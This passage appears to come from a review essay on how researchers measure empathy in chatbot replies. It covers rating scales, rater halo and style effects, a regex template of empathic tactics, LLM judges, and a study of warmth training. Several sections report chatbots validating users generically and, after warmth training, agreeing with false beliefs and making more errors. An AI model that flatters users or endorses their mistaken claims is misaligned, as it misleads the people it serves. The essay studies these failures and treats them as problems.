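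There is also little sign that the students used the subscales differently. The two subscales correlate at about 0.9 across the average scores for each chatbot on each question. Those averages need checking because Copilot and Gemini have identical means and standard deviations on both subscales for four of the five questions, but leaving out the duplicates hardly changes the correlation. Jafarnia and colleagues did not calculate agreement between the two students, so it is unclear how much of a one-point gap another pair would reproduce. The students were also not patients, so they could not say whether they trusted the system with their own illness.

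Other researchers use subscales that follow theories of human empathy more closely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, asked users separately about a chatbot's perspective taking, its concern, and its ability to share their emotions. Users might still answer all three from one overall impression, and only the pattern of their answers can show whether they do.

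### Why consistent items may be a bad sign

Researchers often defend a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently its items rank whatever people are rating. When the items have similar spreads, alpha follows the Spearman–Brown formula, with the number of items in place of the number of raters and the items' average correlation in place of one rater's reliability. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) took six readers' questions from a Swedish newspaper's advice column and had 43 licensed clinicians rate the published expert's answer and one by GPT-4, without knowing which was which. The 208 sets of ratings included one item each for emotional, cognitive and motivational empathy. The three items had an average correlation of 0.74, so alpha should be (3 × 0.74) / (1 + 2 × 0.74), or about 0.895, which is close to the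 reported 0.89.

The same correlation shows how little the separate items add. Researchers can combine three ratings into one weighted sum, called the first principal component, that captures as much of their variation as possible. If all three pairs of items correlate equally, its share is:

(1 + 2 × 0.74) / 3 = 0.83

A single score would therefore capture about 83 per cent of the variation in the three ratings. The remaining 17 per cent contains all the information about how the three kinds of empathy differ, along with much of the random error.

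An alpha of 0.89 suggests that the overall score is dependable, but it doesn't show that the items measure one thing. In Wang and colleagues' data, all the IRI items together had an alpha of 0.78, higher than any of the four subscales, even though personal distress was virtually unrelated to perspective taking. Alpha rose because there were more items. A high alpha also doesn't show what the items have in common. Three near-synonyms would produce a high alpha, and so would a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating.

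The clinicians' ratings show signs of a halo effect. Clinicians guessed who had written each answer and were right only 45 per cent of the time, which is about chance level, but their ratings differed greatly depending on their guess.

| Rating out of 5 | Clinician guessed AI | Clinician guessed expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | 2.42 | 4.12 | 1.70 |
| Cognitive empathy | 2.91 | 4.19 | 1.28 |
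| Motivational empathy | 2.83 | 4.13 | 1.30 |
| Scientific quality | 2.93 | 3.75 | 0.82 |

Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts. Clinicians may also have attributed answers to an expert because they liked them. In either case, a general judgment about the answer seems to have affected all four ratings, including the one unrelated to empathy. But the difference for emotional empathy was twice the difference for scientific quality, so the clinicians were not simply repeating one score.

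Festor and colleagues' results are also evidence against a pure halo effect, because raters scored GPT-4's advice higher than people's on cognitive and motivational empathy but not on emotional empathy. Raters can therefore distinguish somewhat between kinds of empathy, at least when researchers average many ratings, even if most of the variation in single ratings is shared across the subscales.

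### Kumar's result on overlapping items

Kumar and colleagues looked for redundancy with the variance inflation factor (VIF), which shows how well the other items in a framework predict a given item:

VIF = 1 / (1 − share of the item's variation that the other items predict)

If the other questions predict 90 per cent of the variance in a question's scores, its VIF is 1 / 0.10, or 10. In the experts' ratings, the VIF was above 10 for all three questions in Rashkin's framework and for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the questions overlap so much that scoring them separately may not be useful. The experts rated human-written replies, so the result may not apply to AI text.

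Overlap is plausible for Perceived Empathy, where six of the questions ask whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. It is much less plausible for Rashkin's framework, whose questions cover empathy, relevance and fluency. If three items correlate equally, they have to correlate at about 0.93 for every VIF to exceed 10. The clinicians' three empathy items, at 0.74, would have a VIF of 2.7. It would be strange if experts found empathy and fluency harder to tell apart than two kinds of empathy. The experts also agreed with one another more on empathy (median kappa 0.53) than on fluency (0.28), though the kappas should have been similar if the scores were nearly interchangeable.

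The explanation may be that the VIFs were calculated without an intercept, or constant term, which some statistical software leaves out unless the analyst adds one. The result then reflects how far the ratings are from zero as well as how they correlate. Three unrelated items, each with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, would have VIFs of about 11. Kumar and colleagues do not say how they did the calculation, so this is only a possibility. A table of ordinary correlations between the questions would show whether it is right.

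### Differences between replies and differences between models

Qualities that are correlated across chatbots may not be correlated across the replies of a single chatbot. Suppose raters score three replies to a mourner from each of two chatbots on how well each reply acknowledges the mourner's feelings and how much it invites the mourner to say more.

| | Acknowledging feelings | Inviting more |
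|---|---|---|
| Model A, three replies | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Model B, three replies | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each model, the correlation is −1, perhaps because short replies have room for only one of the two qualities. But model B averages 7 on both and model A averages 3, so pooling all six replies gives a correlation of 0.71, which might suggest a single empathy factor. A developer who relied on that factor might train model B to acknowledge feelings more, expecting it to ask more questions too, and find that it asked fewer.

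Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro use EPITOME to code 237 of the exercise coaches' conversations. The coach they had told not to be empathic scored significantly lower on all three codes, so a difference between systems can come from one instruction that suppresses all three behaviours. That doesn't show whether the behaviours rise and fall together across a single coach's replies.

Separating the two levels requires many replies from each of many models. Even the 16 models in *HEART* would be a very small sample for a factor analysis across models, however many replies each one wrote. None of the studies discussed here has tested whether ratings of empathy have the same structure across replies as across models. Models' answers to questionnaires about themselves would not show this, because they are not ratings of replies to someone in distress.

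### Comparing chatbots with people

Saying that a chatbot scored higher than a doctor assumes that the scale works in the same way for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. For each item, a factor model predicts:

expected rating = starting level + loading × underlying attribute

Suppose a mourner gives a friend's reply and a chatbot's reply both a 4 for concern. The mourner might still give the chatbot only a 3 for sharing their feelings, because they doubt that software has feelings. The shared-feelings item could then have the same loading for both replies but a starting level one point lower for the chatbot. The more items a scale has about shared feelings rather than concern, the more it would favour the friend.

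Researchers test for this in steps, checking first that the same items group together in both populations, then that the loadings are equal, and finally that the starting levels are equal. They can safely compare averages only if all three conditions hold. Wang and colleagues ran these tests on men and women with their best model of the IRI, and all three conditions held. They could therefore interpret women's higher scores on empathic concern as a difference in reported concern rather than in how the two sexes used the items. They found no significant difference in perspective taking.

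None of the studies discussed here has tested invariance between human-written and AI-written replies. Hiding the author removes the effect of raters' beliefs about the source, but the texts still differ. For example, AI-written replies tend to be more polished, and polished wording could raise ratings of understanding more than ratings of concern. PETS cannot be used for this test as it stands, because its items refer to "the system". Its designers also began from the view that people may perceive empathy in machines differently. If they are right, even the first condition could fail.

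Much of the existing research, including most of the health studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review, cannot be reanalysed to find out, because it measured empathy with a single question, which has no pattern of loadings to compare. Even *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which used factor analysis to develop a measure of chatbot flattery from a pool of 30 items, measured empathy with the single statement "The responder is empathetic". Festor and colleagues' first experiment is more promising because it produced about 3,200 sets of ratings on three kinds of empathy for human and GPT-4 advice. If the starting levels turned out to differ from item to item, the size of AI's advantage would depend partly on which questions researchers asked.

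## Whether raters respond to understanding or to style

If polished wording raises empathy ratings, a reply could score well without showing any understanding of the person it answers. In the 1960s, psychotherapy researchers had the same worry about therapists and tested it by removing the clients' speech from recordings of therapy.

### Erasing the client

Charles Truax (1966) had four raters score therapists' empathy in short segments of therapy, both complete and with the client's words removed. Truax's scale defined accurate empathy partly as sensitivity to the client's current feelings, so raters who couldn't hear the client should have struggled to use it. Yet the two sets of scores correlated 0.68, about as closely as the reliability of the ratings allowed. Critics concluded that the raters had been responding to something other than this sensitivity, such as the therapist's manner.

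Flaws in the study could have inflated that correlation. The 50 segments came from only five therapists, so raters may have recognized a voice they had already judged good or bad. Some raters also heard the erased version first, which may have taught them to listen only to the therapist. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian repeated the test with better controls in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*.

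They recorded seven-minute interviews by 64 students acting as counsellors. Nine volunteers served as clients, each describing a difficulty with someone important in their life. Raters heard two excerpts from each interview, each half its length, one complete and one with the client's speech erased. Both excerpts came from the same half for 32 counsellors, and from different halves for the other 32 so that raters could not repeat a score they remembered. In the erased versions, an editor put a pause of three to five seconds between the counsellor's remarks to hide how long the client had talked. Four raters, two from each of two training backgrounds, scored all the complete recordings and returned the tape before they received the erased ones.

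When raters heard the same half both times, the two sets of scores correlated 0.61. The average of the four raters had a reliability of 0.65 with the client present and 0.69 with the client erased. Correcting for this unreliability gives:

0.61 / √(0.65 × 0.69) = 0.91

On this estimate, the same counsellors nearly always seemed empathic whether or not raters could hear the client. Erasing the client's speech did not significantly change the average score either.

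The 0.91 is probably too high, however. The same four people rated both versions, so any liking for a particular counsellor raised the correlation, but the correction treats such liking as error. Raters also heard the complete recordings first and may have remembered the client's story. When they heard different halves, the correlation was 0.51, or 0.76 after correction, though some of that drop may be due to real changes in the counsellor's behaviour. The samples were also small. With 32 counsellors, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.61 runs from about 0.33 to 0.79.

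Rennie and colleagues caution that their raters agreed poorly with one another. The average correlation between two raters was 0.32 for the complete recordings and 0.33 for the erased ones, lower than other studies usually reported. Raters who agreed more closely might have relied more on the client's words.

Rennie and colleagues had coders classify each counsellor's remarks and tone of voice to find out what the raters were responding to. Remarks that invited the client to talk correlated 0.39 with empathy scores when raters could hear the client and 0.38 when they could not. The correlations for an energetic, caring voice were 0.32 and 0.34. Six such features together explained about 31 per cent of the variation in each set of scores, or nearly half of the reliable variation.

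Raters did use style, but this doesn't show that they ignored understanding. Erasing the client's words removes information, but the counsellor was still replying to that client, and the replies often reveal what the client said. A rater who hears "You sound hurt that she never called" can guess most of it. Counsellors who listen well may also speak more warmly and ask more open questions.

Some evidence also suggests that raters notice when a remark doesn't fit. Avery, D'Augelli and Danish (1976), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Construct Validity of Empathic Understanding Ratings*, found that experienced raters tended to score a therapist's response higher when they had not heard what the client said just before it. Presumably, hearing the client helped raters recognize that some responses were less perceptive than they sounded.

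A similar test on text gives an equally ambiguous result. Sharma and colleagues retrained their EPITOME software to predict the human codes from the reply alone, without the help-seeker's post. Its accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across the three codes and two websites, though the loss was up to 8 points on a measure that gives rare codes the same weight as common ones. The human coders had read the posts, but the software could reproduce most of their judgments without them. As with the recordings, every reply in the data was paired with the post it answered.

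### A template for empathic replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues asked what chatbots do in replies that people find empathic. They identified ten "tactics" that a coder can mark in a text.

| Letter | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| P | Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| V | Validation | "You're not overreacting" |
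| E | Empowerment | "You are going to get through this" |
| A | Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| I | Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| R | Reappraisal | "that was out of your control" |

The other three tactics are asking questions, offering assistance and disclosing a similar experience of one's own.

Once coders have labelled each phrase, a reply becomes a string of letters, and researchers can search for patterns in it with regular expressions, a notation that programmers use for searching text. The full template is:

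`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

A question mark means the element is optional. Brackets with a plus sign mean one or more of the listed tactics, in any order. A shorter reply also matches if it follows the template from the beginning and stops at the end of one of the later bracketed groups.

One of the paper's examples is a reply by GPT-4 Turbo to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm.

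| Part of the template | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| `X?` | Says "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | Restates the player's rage, then calls strong feelings about a hobby understandable |
| `[XE]?` | Expresses concern |
| `[AIP]+` | Restates that the game is leading to self-harm |
| `[VXER]+` | Calls recognizing the problem an important first step |
| `[AIP]+` | Suggests time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, and explains how they help |
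| `[VXER]+` | Reframes losing as part of learning |
| `[AIP]+` | Suggests talking to someone trusted or to a therapist |

The template ends there, having covered 80.8 per cent of the reply.

Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template from a first study, which compared 303 LLM replies to Reddit posts with 290 by people with a psychology background. They then tested it on 2,962 replies by newer models and 1,000 popular Reddit comments. The table shows the percentage of replies that matched the template's opening (its first four parts) and the percentage that matched the whole template.

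| Who wrote the replies | Opening | Full template |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| People with a psychology background | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% |
| **Second study** | | |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% |

After the opening, the template accepts the seven lettered tactics in any order. Its two alternating groups, `[AIP]` and `[VXER]`, contain all seven between them, so any sequence of the seven can be divided into alternating runs from the two groups. A reply that matches the opening therefore fails only if it asks a question, offers assistance or describes the writer's own experience before the last group begins.

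The finding therefore mainly shows that chatbots acknowledge the problem before going on to advice, information or more paraphrasing, and that they rarely use the three tactics the template leaves out. In the first study, no model disclosed an experience of its own, whereas 68 per cent of the Reddit comments included a personal experience. The models asked questions in only 1 to 11 per cent of replies. A comment that began "I lost my dad too" would fail to match the template at the first word. People may also have templates, but a search designed around the habits of LLMs would miss them.

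Newer models have since replaced all six. They probably still have the habit of validating, since Chi and colleagues found soothing behaviours in most of GPT-5.6's replies, but nobody has reported whether the full template still fits newer models' replies.

### Whether the template explains the ratings

Raters in the first study, who did not know who had written the replies, rated all three models' replies as more empathic than people's. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models do well because they use a template that people like.

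This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. The models' replies matched the template more often and scored higher, but they also differed from the human replies in many other ways, including fluency. In addition, the people were instructed to write as a close friend, while the models were instructed to write as a peer supporter. The paper reports no empathy ratings for the second study.

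The existing data would allow a better test. About 117 of the 290 human replies matched the template, so researchers could compare their ratings with those of the other 173. If the template matters, the matching replies should score higher even though people wrote all of them. An even better test would be an experiment in which researchers move the acknowledgment from the beginning of a reply to the end, without changing anything else, and see whether the score falls.

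Even if the template did raise ratings, that would not show whether raters were rewarding understanding, because a reply can match the template whether or not its paraphrase is perceptive. In the reply to the mourner, "I'm so sorry" is an emotional expression (X), "Grief has no schedule" is validation (V), and a coder could count the remark about the unread emails as paraphrasing (P). The resulting sequence, XVP, matches the template. It would still match if the remark about the emails were replaced with "It sounds like this is really hard for you."

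### How much of the advantage is length

Longer replies may seem more empathic because they look like more effort. They may also contain more empathy, since they have room to respond to more of what someone wrote. Muthukumar found that length predicted compassion ratings and recommends longer replies that address several aspects of a situation, but the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of addressing more of the situation.

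One study in Howcroft and colleagues' review compared full-length and brief ChatGPT answers with those of plastic surgery clinicians. Only the full-length answers scored significantly higher than the clinicians' (p = 0.125 for the brief ones), which suggests that length may affect ratings. However, the nonsignificant result doesn't show that the brief answers had no advantage, and shortening an answer removes content as well as words.

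*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* compared AI replies averaging 1,471 characters with clinicians' replies averaging 254. For clinicians' replies, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with an increase of 0.23 standard deviations in raters' satisfaction. For AI replies, the increase in satisfaction was 0.10 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Extra words may help a very short reply more than one that is already long. However, the study measured satisfaction, and raters can be satisfied with a reply for reasons other than empathy.

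Gueorguieva and colleagues' word counts are the best evidence that length doesn't fully explain the scores. In their first study, human and GPT-4 Turbo replies both averaged 234 words. Qwen2.5's averaged 166 and Llama 3.1's 147, yet raters scored both models higher than people. Length could therefore explain much of ChatGPT's lead over hurried doctors, but not its lead over people who take their time.

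### Which features go with higher scores

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* examined the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 65 of the questions from Ayers's study. Trained coders who didn't know who had written the answers scored each one on 13 features, from 1 ("not present") to 3 ("very present").

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 |
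| Personalized, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The largest difference was in how rushed the answers seemed, which has as much to do with volunteers answering strangers on Reddit as with ChatGPT. But the coders also found more personalized listening in ChatGPT's answers, which is closer to understanding than to style and counts against the view that the chatbot won on politeness alone. However, the coders may have been open to the same influences as other raters, and might have mistaken a fluent restatement of the question for listening.

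The researchers then grouped the features and used the groups to predict how empathic online participants found each answer. The groups explained 62 per cent of the variation in ratings of physicians' answers but only 22 per cent for ChatGPT's. Answers from both sources scored higher when they contained more validation, reassurance and listening.

Validation varied more in ChatGPT's answers than in the physicians', and the spread of empathy ratings was about the same, so this difference can't be explained by ChatGPT's answers being too alike for validation to predict their ratings. Apart from chance differences between raters, something the coders did not record must have influenced the ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It could have been how well an answer fitted the patient's particular fear, or some unrecorded feature of the prose. With only 65 answers of each kind, both percentages are approximate.

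### Warmth that ignores what someone said

A warm reply may seem hollow only to someone who has received several like it. In *MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 29 young Korean adults worked through 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o, which also answered them as a character with a set personality. Many complained afterwards that the chatbot validated whatever they disclosed without engaging with it. One described it as "picking keywords from what I said" and returning generic statements.

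In one exchange, a participant wrote that staying home during the pandemic had left them depressed, and that the time off afterwards was hard too. GPT-4o replied that it sounded like they had been through a lot, said it was glad they were enjoying their club activities now, and suggested moving on to the next question. The acknowledgement would probably earn some credit on any empathy scale. However, the list of questions may have led the chatbot to hurry people along, so it may do this less often in ordinary use.

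Hong and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having GPT-4o criticize and rewrite each reply before sending it, and tested this on another 53 participants. The rewritten replies sounded more natural but were no more responsive to what people disclosed. Among participants whose chatbot had a personality similar to their own, 10 of 16 found it too positive or agreeable, compared with 1 of 13 in the first group.

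Hong and colleagues also tested whether an automatic empathy score would have detected these failures. They applied Sharma and colleagues' EPITOME measure to the conversations of 20 participants who had described hollow, excessive or unconditional empathy and nine who had described well-judged empathy. None of the scores differed significantly between the groups. With so few people, the comparison could have detected only a large difference, and translating the conversations from Korean may have hidden smaller ones. Still, a score used to detect hollow empathy should differ greatly between these groups.

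Even with human raters, the usual rating studies would have trouble detecting this kind of failure, because a rater who sees one reply cannot know that the chatbot would have sent much the same reply to anyone. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the predictable rhythm only after several interactions. Each of their raters saw between four and eight replies, but these came from a mixture of writers and answered different people.

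LLM judges could in principle compare thousands of replies, but those in *HEART* tended to favor generic warmth when they disagreed with people. Better instructions may help. The judge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* receives the user's question along with the reply, and is instructed to give 5 out of 5 only to replies that are "nuanced, and emotionally precise" and a 2 to generic sympathy. But it is also told not to confuse empathy with correctness, and is never told to check whether the reply names the feelings the user described. A judge could therefore follow these instructions and still give a high score to a precise description of the wrong feeling.

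### Why a common form can still be good support

Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that responding with the same template in every context is, almost by definition, somewhat insensitive to context. That seems too strong. Doctors often take a patient's history in a fixed order and can still listen to the answers. A chatbot can likewise begin every reply with a paraphrase but paraphrase something different each time. They acknowledge that LLM replies are coherent and often refer back to what the user wrote.

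Experts also consider validating and paraphrasing part of expressed empathy. In their study of coaching, Kumar and colleagues include validating emotions and paraphrasing someone's experiences among the behaviours that good supporters should show. A measure of expressed empathy that ignored these behaviours would omit part of the construct. Good replies will look alike if most of them both validate and paraphrase.

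People with relevant training may have learned a similar form. About 40 per cent of the replies by people with a psychology background matched the template, compared with 6 per cent of the Reddit comments. But the psychology group, unlike the Reddit commenters, had been told to write the most empathic reply they could. Gueorguieva and colleagues also can't rule out that some of the psychology group used AI.

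Users sometimes value the familiar phrases. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study based on diaries, interviews and chat transcripts, AI systems usually answered emotional disclosures by reflecting the feeling back, with openings such as "It sounds like you're going through...". Some participants wrote that they felt heard, and the researchers think the reflecting was probably why. Hong and colleagues' participants received similar acknowledgments but found them empty. The two groups may have reacted differently because of what came after the opening.

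The template follows only part of what communication experts recommend. Kumar and colleagues' framework also rewards questions that encourage people to say more, and counts unsolicited advice against a supporter. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the models seldom asked questions and gave advice in 89 to 99 per cent of their replies, though some of the Reddit users had no doubt asked for it. If raters still score such replies as highly empathic, they may be using a narrower idea of empathy than the experts do.

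### Pairing replies with the wrong message

The best way to separate understanding from style is to pair the same reply with a different message, one it doesn't fit. Because the reply is unchanged, its length, tone and polish cannot explain any change in its score. The score should fall if raters respond to understanding and stay the same if they respond only to style.

The wrong message has to be similar to the right one, because raters could reject a reply about a dead father under a post about a lost job just by checking the topic. Suppose a second mourner's father also died in March, and this mourner hasn't opened the father's emails either, but the two had quarrelled and the mourner is afraid of what the emails contain. The reply suggesting that the unread emails are "a way of still having something from him to read" would fit the facts of this message but not the mourner's fear.

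A generic reply of the same length and warmth provides a comparison: "I'm so sorry. Grief has no schedule, and it makes complete sense that some days will feel so much heavier than others right now." It suits both mourners about equally well. If raters respond to understanding, their average scores might look like these invented ones:

| Reply | Read with the first mourner's message | Read with the second mourner's message |
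|---|---|---|
| Remark about the emails | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Generic reply | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If raters respond to understanding, the specific reply should score higher than the generic one when its guess is right and lower when its guess is wrong. If they respond only to style, all four scores should be about the same. Results would probably fall in between, and the amount by which the specific reply's score drops when its guess is wrong would show how much understanding matters to the score.

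Different people should rate the two pairings, so that nobody remembers an earlier score, and each pairing needs enough raters to average out differences in taste. Researchers could also test recipients by sending some a reply written for them and others a reply written for someone in a similar situation, then asking how understood they felt and explaining the procedure afterwards.

No study seems to have used such a test on people's empathy ratings of AI-written replies, or to have asked people to rate those replies without seeing the original message. The closest test examined software. In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 conversations from each of two unrelated collections, one of general chat and one of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. They inserted stock phrases such as "I'm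 sorry" or "What happened?" into the replies and ran the EPITOME software on the edited conversations.

| Code | General chat: replies the software marked empathic | Technical support: replies the software marked empathic |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 997 of 1,000 | 992 of 1,000 |
| Interpretations | 695 of 1,000 | 444 of 1,000 |
| Explorations | 969 of 1,000 | 994 of 1,000 |

When the inserted phrase was always "I feel the same way", the software classified about 99 per cent of the replies in both collections as containing an interpretation. Lee and colleagues conclude that the software relies on the surface form of a reply.

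The coding scheme may be partly at fault. EPITOME counts "What happened?" as a weak exploration, so software that labels it that way may be following the definition. Lee and colleagues assumed that the altered replies were not empathic and did not ask people to rate them. The software also predates today's LLM judges, which may use context much more. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, a 2025 paper on models of empathy, repeats the warning about ignoring context but does not investigate it.

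Other researchers already have most of the materials for a proper test. *Mitigating Unhelpfulness in Emotional Support Conversations with Multifaceted AI Feedback* (2024) swapped replies between emotional-support conversations to train software to recognize incoherent ones. *EMPA* keeps a reply fixed while reversing what the person being helped wants from it, and separately replaces real replies with warm platitudes. Both EMPA procedures test an automated score instead of human raters. Gueorguieva and colleagues have LLM replies to 101 posts on five kinds of problem, including family, work and romantic relationships. They could swap replies between similar posts and recruit another few hundred raters for little more than the cost of their original rating study.

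## Whether empathy scores are distinct from warmth, quality and agreement

A rater could check that a reply fits the message and still score something other than empathy. For example, the reply "Your sister's wrong. What was he like?" takes the mourner's side in a family argument. A rater who gives it a 5 may be rewarding empathy, friendliness, a good question or agreement. Good replies often have several of these qualities at once, so researchers also have to measure friendliness, question quality and agreement to find out which qualities the score reflects.

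### The multitrait–multimethod table

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test whether scores measure distinct traits. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. The table helps them tell whether two scores correlate because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same method.

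The invented example below covers three traits of chatbot replies: empathy (E), answer quality (Q) and agreement with the user (A). People (P) and an LLM judge (L) rate all three. Trained coders (C) count phrases that convey understanding for empathy, correct facts for quality, and statements that endorse the user's view for agreement. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | P-E | P-Q | P-A | L-E | L-Q | L-A | C-E | C-Q | C-A |
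|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P-E** | (.80) | | | | | | | | |
| **P-Q** | .45 | (.82) | | | | | | | |
| **P-A** | .50 | .30 | (.78) | | | | | | |
| **L-E** | **.55** | .30 | .35 | (.92) | | | | | |
| **L-Q** | .30 | **.60** | .20 | .70 | (.93) | | | | |
| **L-A** | .35 | .20 | **.58** | .65 | .50 | (.90) | | | |
| **C-E** | **.50** | .20 | .25 | **.48** | .22 | .26 | (.75) | | |
| **C-Q** | .15 | **.55** | .10 | .20 | **.52** | .12 | .15 | (.85) | |
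| **C-A** | .25 | .10 | **.60** | .28 | .12 | **.56** | .20 | .05 | (.88) |

The bold figures are correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods. They should be high, and at .48 to .60 they are reasonably so. Correlations between different traits measured by different methods should be the lowest in the table, and they range from .10 to .35. They needn't be zero, because an attentive reply may well be both kinder and more accurate.

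Correlations between different traits measured by the same method should also be lower than the bold figures, but the LLM judge's empathy scores correlate .70 with its own quality scores and only .55 with people's empathy ratings. If empathy and quality were really that closely related, the judge's empathy scores should also correlate strongly with people's quality ratings, but that correlation is only .30. Much of the .70 therefore comes from the judge, probably through a halo effect. The judge's reliability for empathy is .92, the highest of the three, so a researcher who looked only at reliability would have chosen it.

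People's ratings are a borderline case because their empathy ratings correlate .50 with their own agreement ratings and no more strongly with the coders' count of empathic phrases. The coders distinguish the traits best.

None of the studies discussed here fills in the whole table for chatbot empathy, but several supply parts of it.

### When counting and rating disagree

Most of the studies in Howcroft's review used ratings, and most favoured AI. One of the two exceptions, a 2024 dermatology study by Li and colleagues (not the team that built the exercise coaches), instead had coders count markers of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in transcripts. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the clinicians used more markers in total, but the AI used more markers of compassion.

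This could be a conflict between methods. If raters respond mainly to compassion, a chatbot could win on ratings and lose on a count that gives a thank-you the same weight as an expression of sympathy. But the study differed from the others in more than its method. It was the only one to use Med-PaLM 2, a model built for medical questions, and a human expert reviewed the model's replies and blocked unsafe ones. The specialty may matter too, because the other exception was also in dermatology, even though it used ordinary ratings.

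Counts of empathic language do not generally favour people over chatbots either. Coders found more validation in ChatGPT's answers to Ayers's questions than in the physicians'. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) sorted text into 28 emotional categories and found more "caring" in models' replies than in physicians'. For emotional patient narratives, the "caring" figure was 92 per cent for GPT-5 and 82 per cent for Claude.

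The same analysis is relevant to agreement, because GPT-5's text also scored 92 per cent for "approval" and most of the models expressed disapproval less often than physicians did. A measure that counted approval as empathy would give higher scores for both tendencies. However, approval and caring do not always occur together. Mixtral's rephrased answers scored only 23.5 per cent for approval, though they reached 92 per cent for caring on the patient narratives.

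Researchers would have to apply counts and ratings to the same replies to find out whether the two methods conflict. Even then, agreement on which reply is better wouldn't show that both methods had measured empathy. *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT's reply ranked above a physician's in the human evaluation and on every automatic measure. One automatic judgment cited both the reply's acknowledgement of the patient's concerns and its "more detailed explanation", which is a matter of answer quality.

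### Why agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rubric for emotional-support chatbots and applies it to 49 models. Judges from five model families correlated between 0.47 and 0.63 individually, and about 0.84 as a panel. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts roughly that higher figure when averaging five judges that correlate at about 0.5. Four judges from different families also gave similar results on existing conversations between people.

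In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these figures are closer to the reliabilities in brackets than to the correlations in bold. The judges come from different developers, but they read the same transcripts and apply the same rubric, so they are versions of one method. Their agreement may partly reflect shared biases, as it might among *HEART*'s LLM judges.

When Huang and colleagues rewrote the rubric so that judges could score by counting, the spread between the stronger judges' scores fell by 85 per cent, and they matched exactly in 19 of 20 cases. This closer agreement didn't show that what the judges counted was good support.

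The correlation with human ratings was much lower, at about 0.40, and only 0.15 on a statistic that handles tied ratings better. These figures are weak evidence of poor convergent validity, because the human ratings were supporters' own judgments of how relevant their replies had been. Relevance isn't empathy, and people are poor judges of how well they have helped. The 0.40 is therefore a correlation between different traits measured by different methods, which Campbell and Fiske would expect to be low. A proper test would compare the judges' scores with recipients' ratings of the same quality, and that comparison is missing.

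Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, but acknowledge that their other evidence doesn't replace a human test of the same rubric. Some of that evidence is stronger than agreement among judges. They had the judges score artificial test models that should differ in known ways, and 13 of their 16 predictions were correct.

The rubric also showed a change in one behaviour that was hidden in the overall score. "Advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice, fell by 2.44 points on a 10-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average of all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen rather than solve the problem raised its restraint score by 3.46 points. A judge that repeated a general impression on every dimension could not have produced this pattern. Still, the nine dimensions mostly varied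 together, with a single component accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in their scores.

### What happens when a model becomes warmer

Another approach is to change one trait and see what happens to the others. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same factual and medical questions.

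Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. They made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users.

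Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left a 6.99-point increase in errors. Three models trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better, so training on these conversations did not by itself cause the errors.

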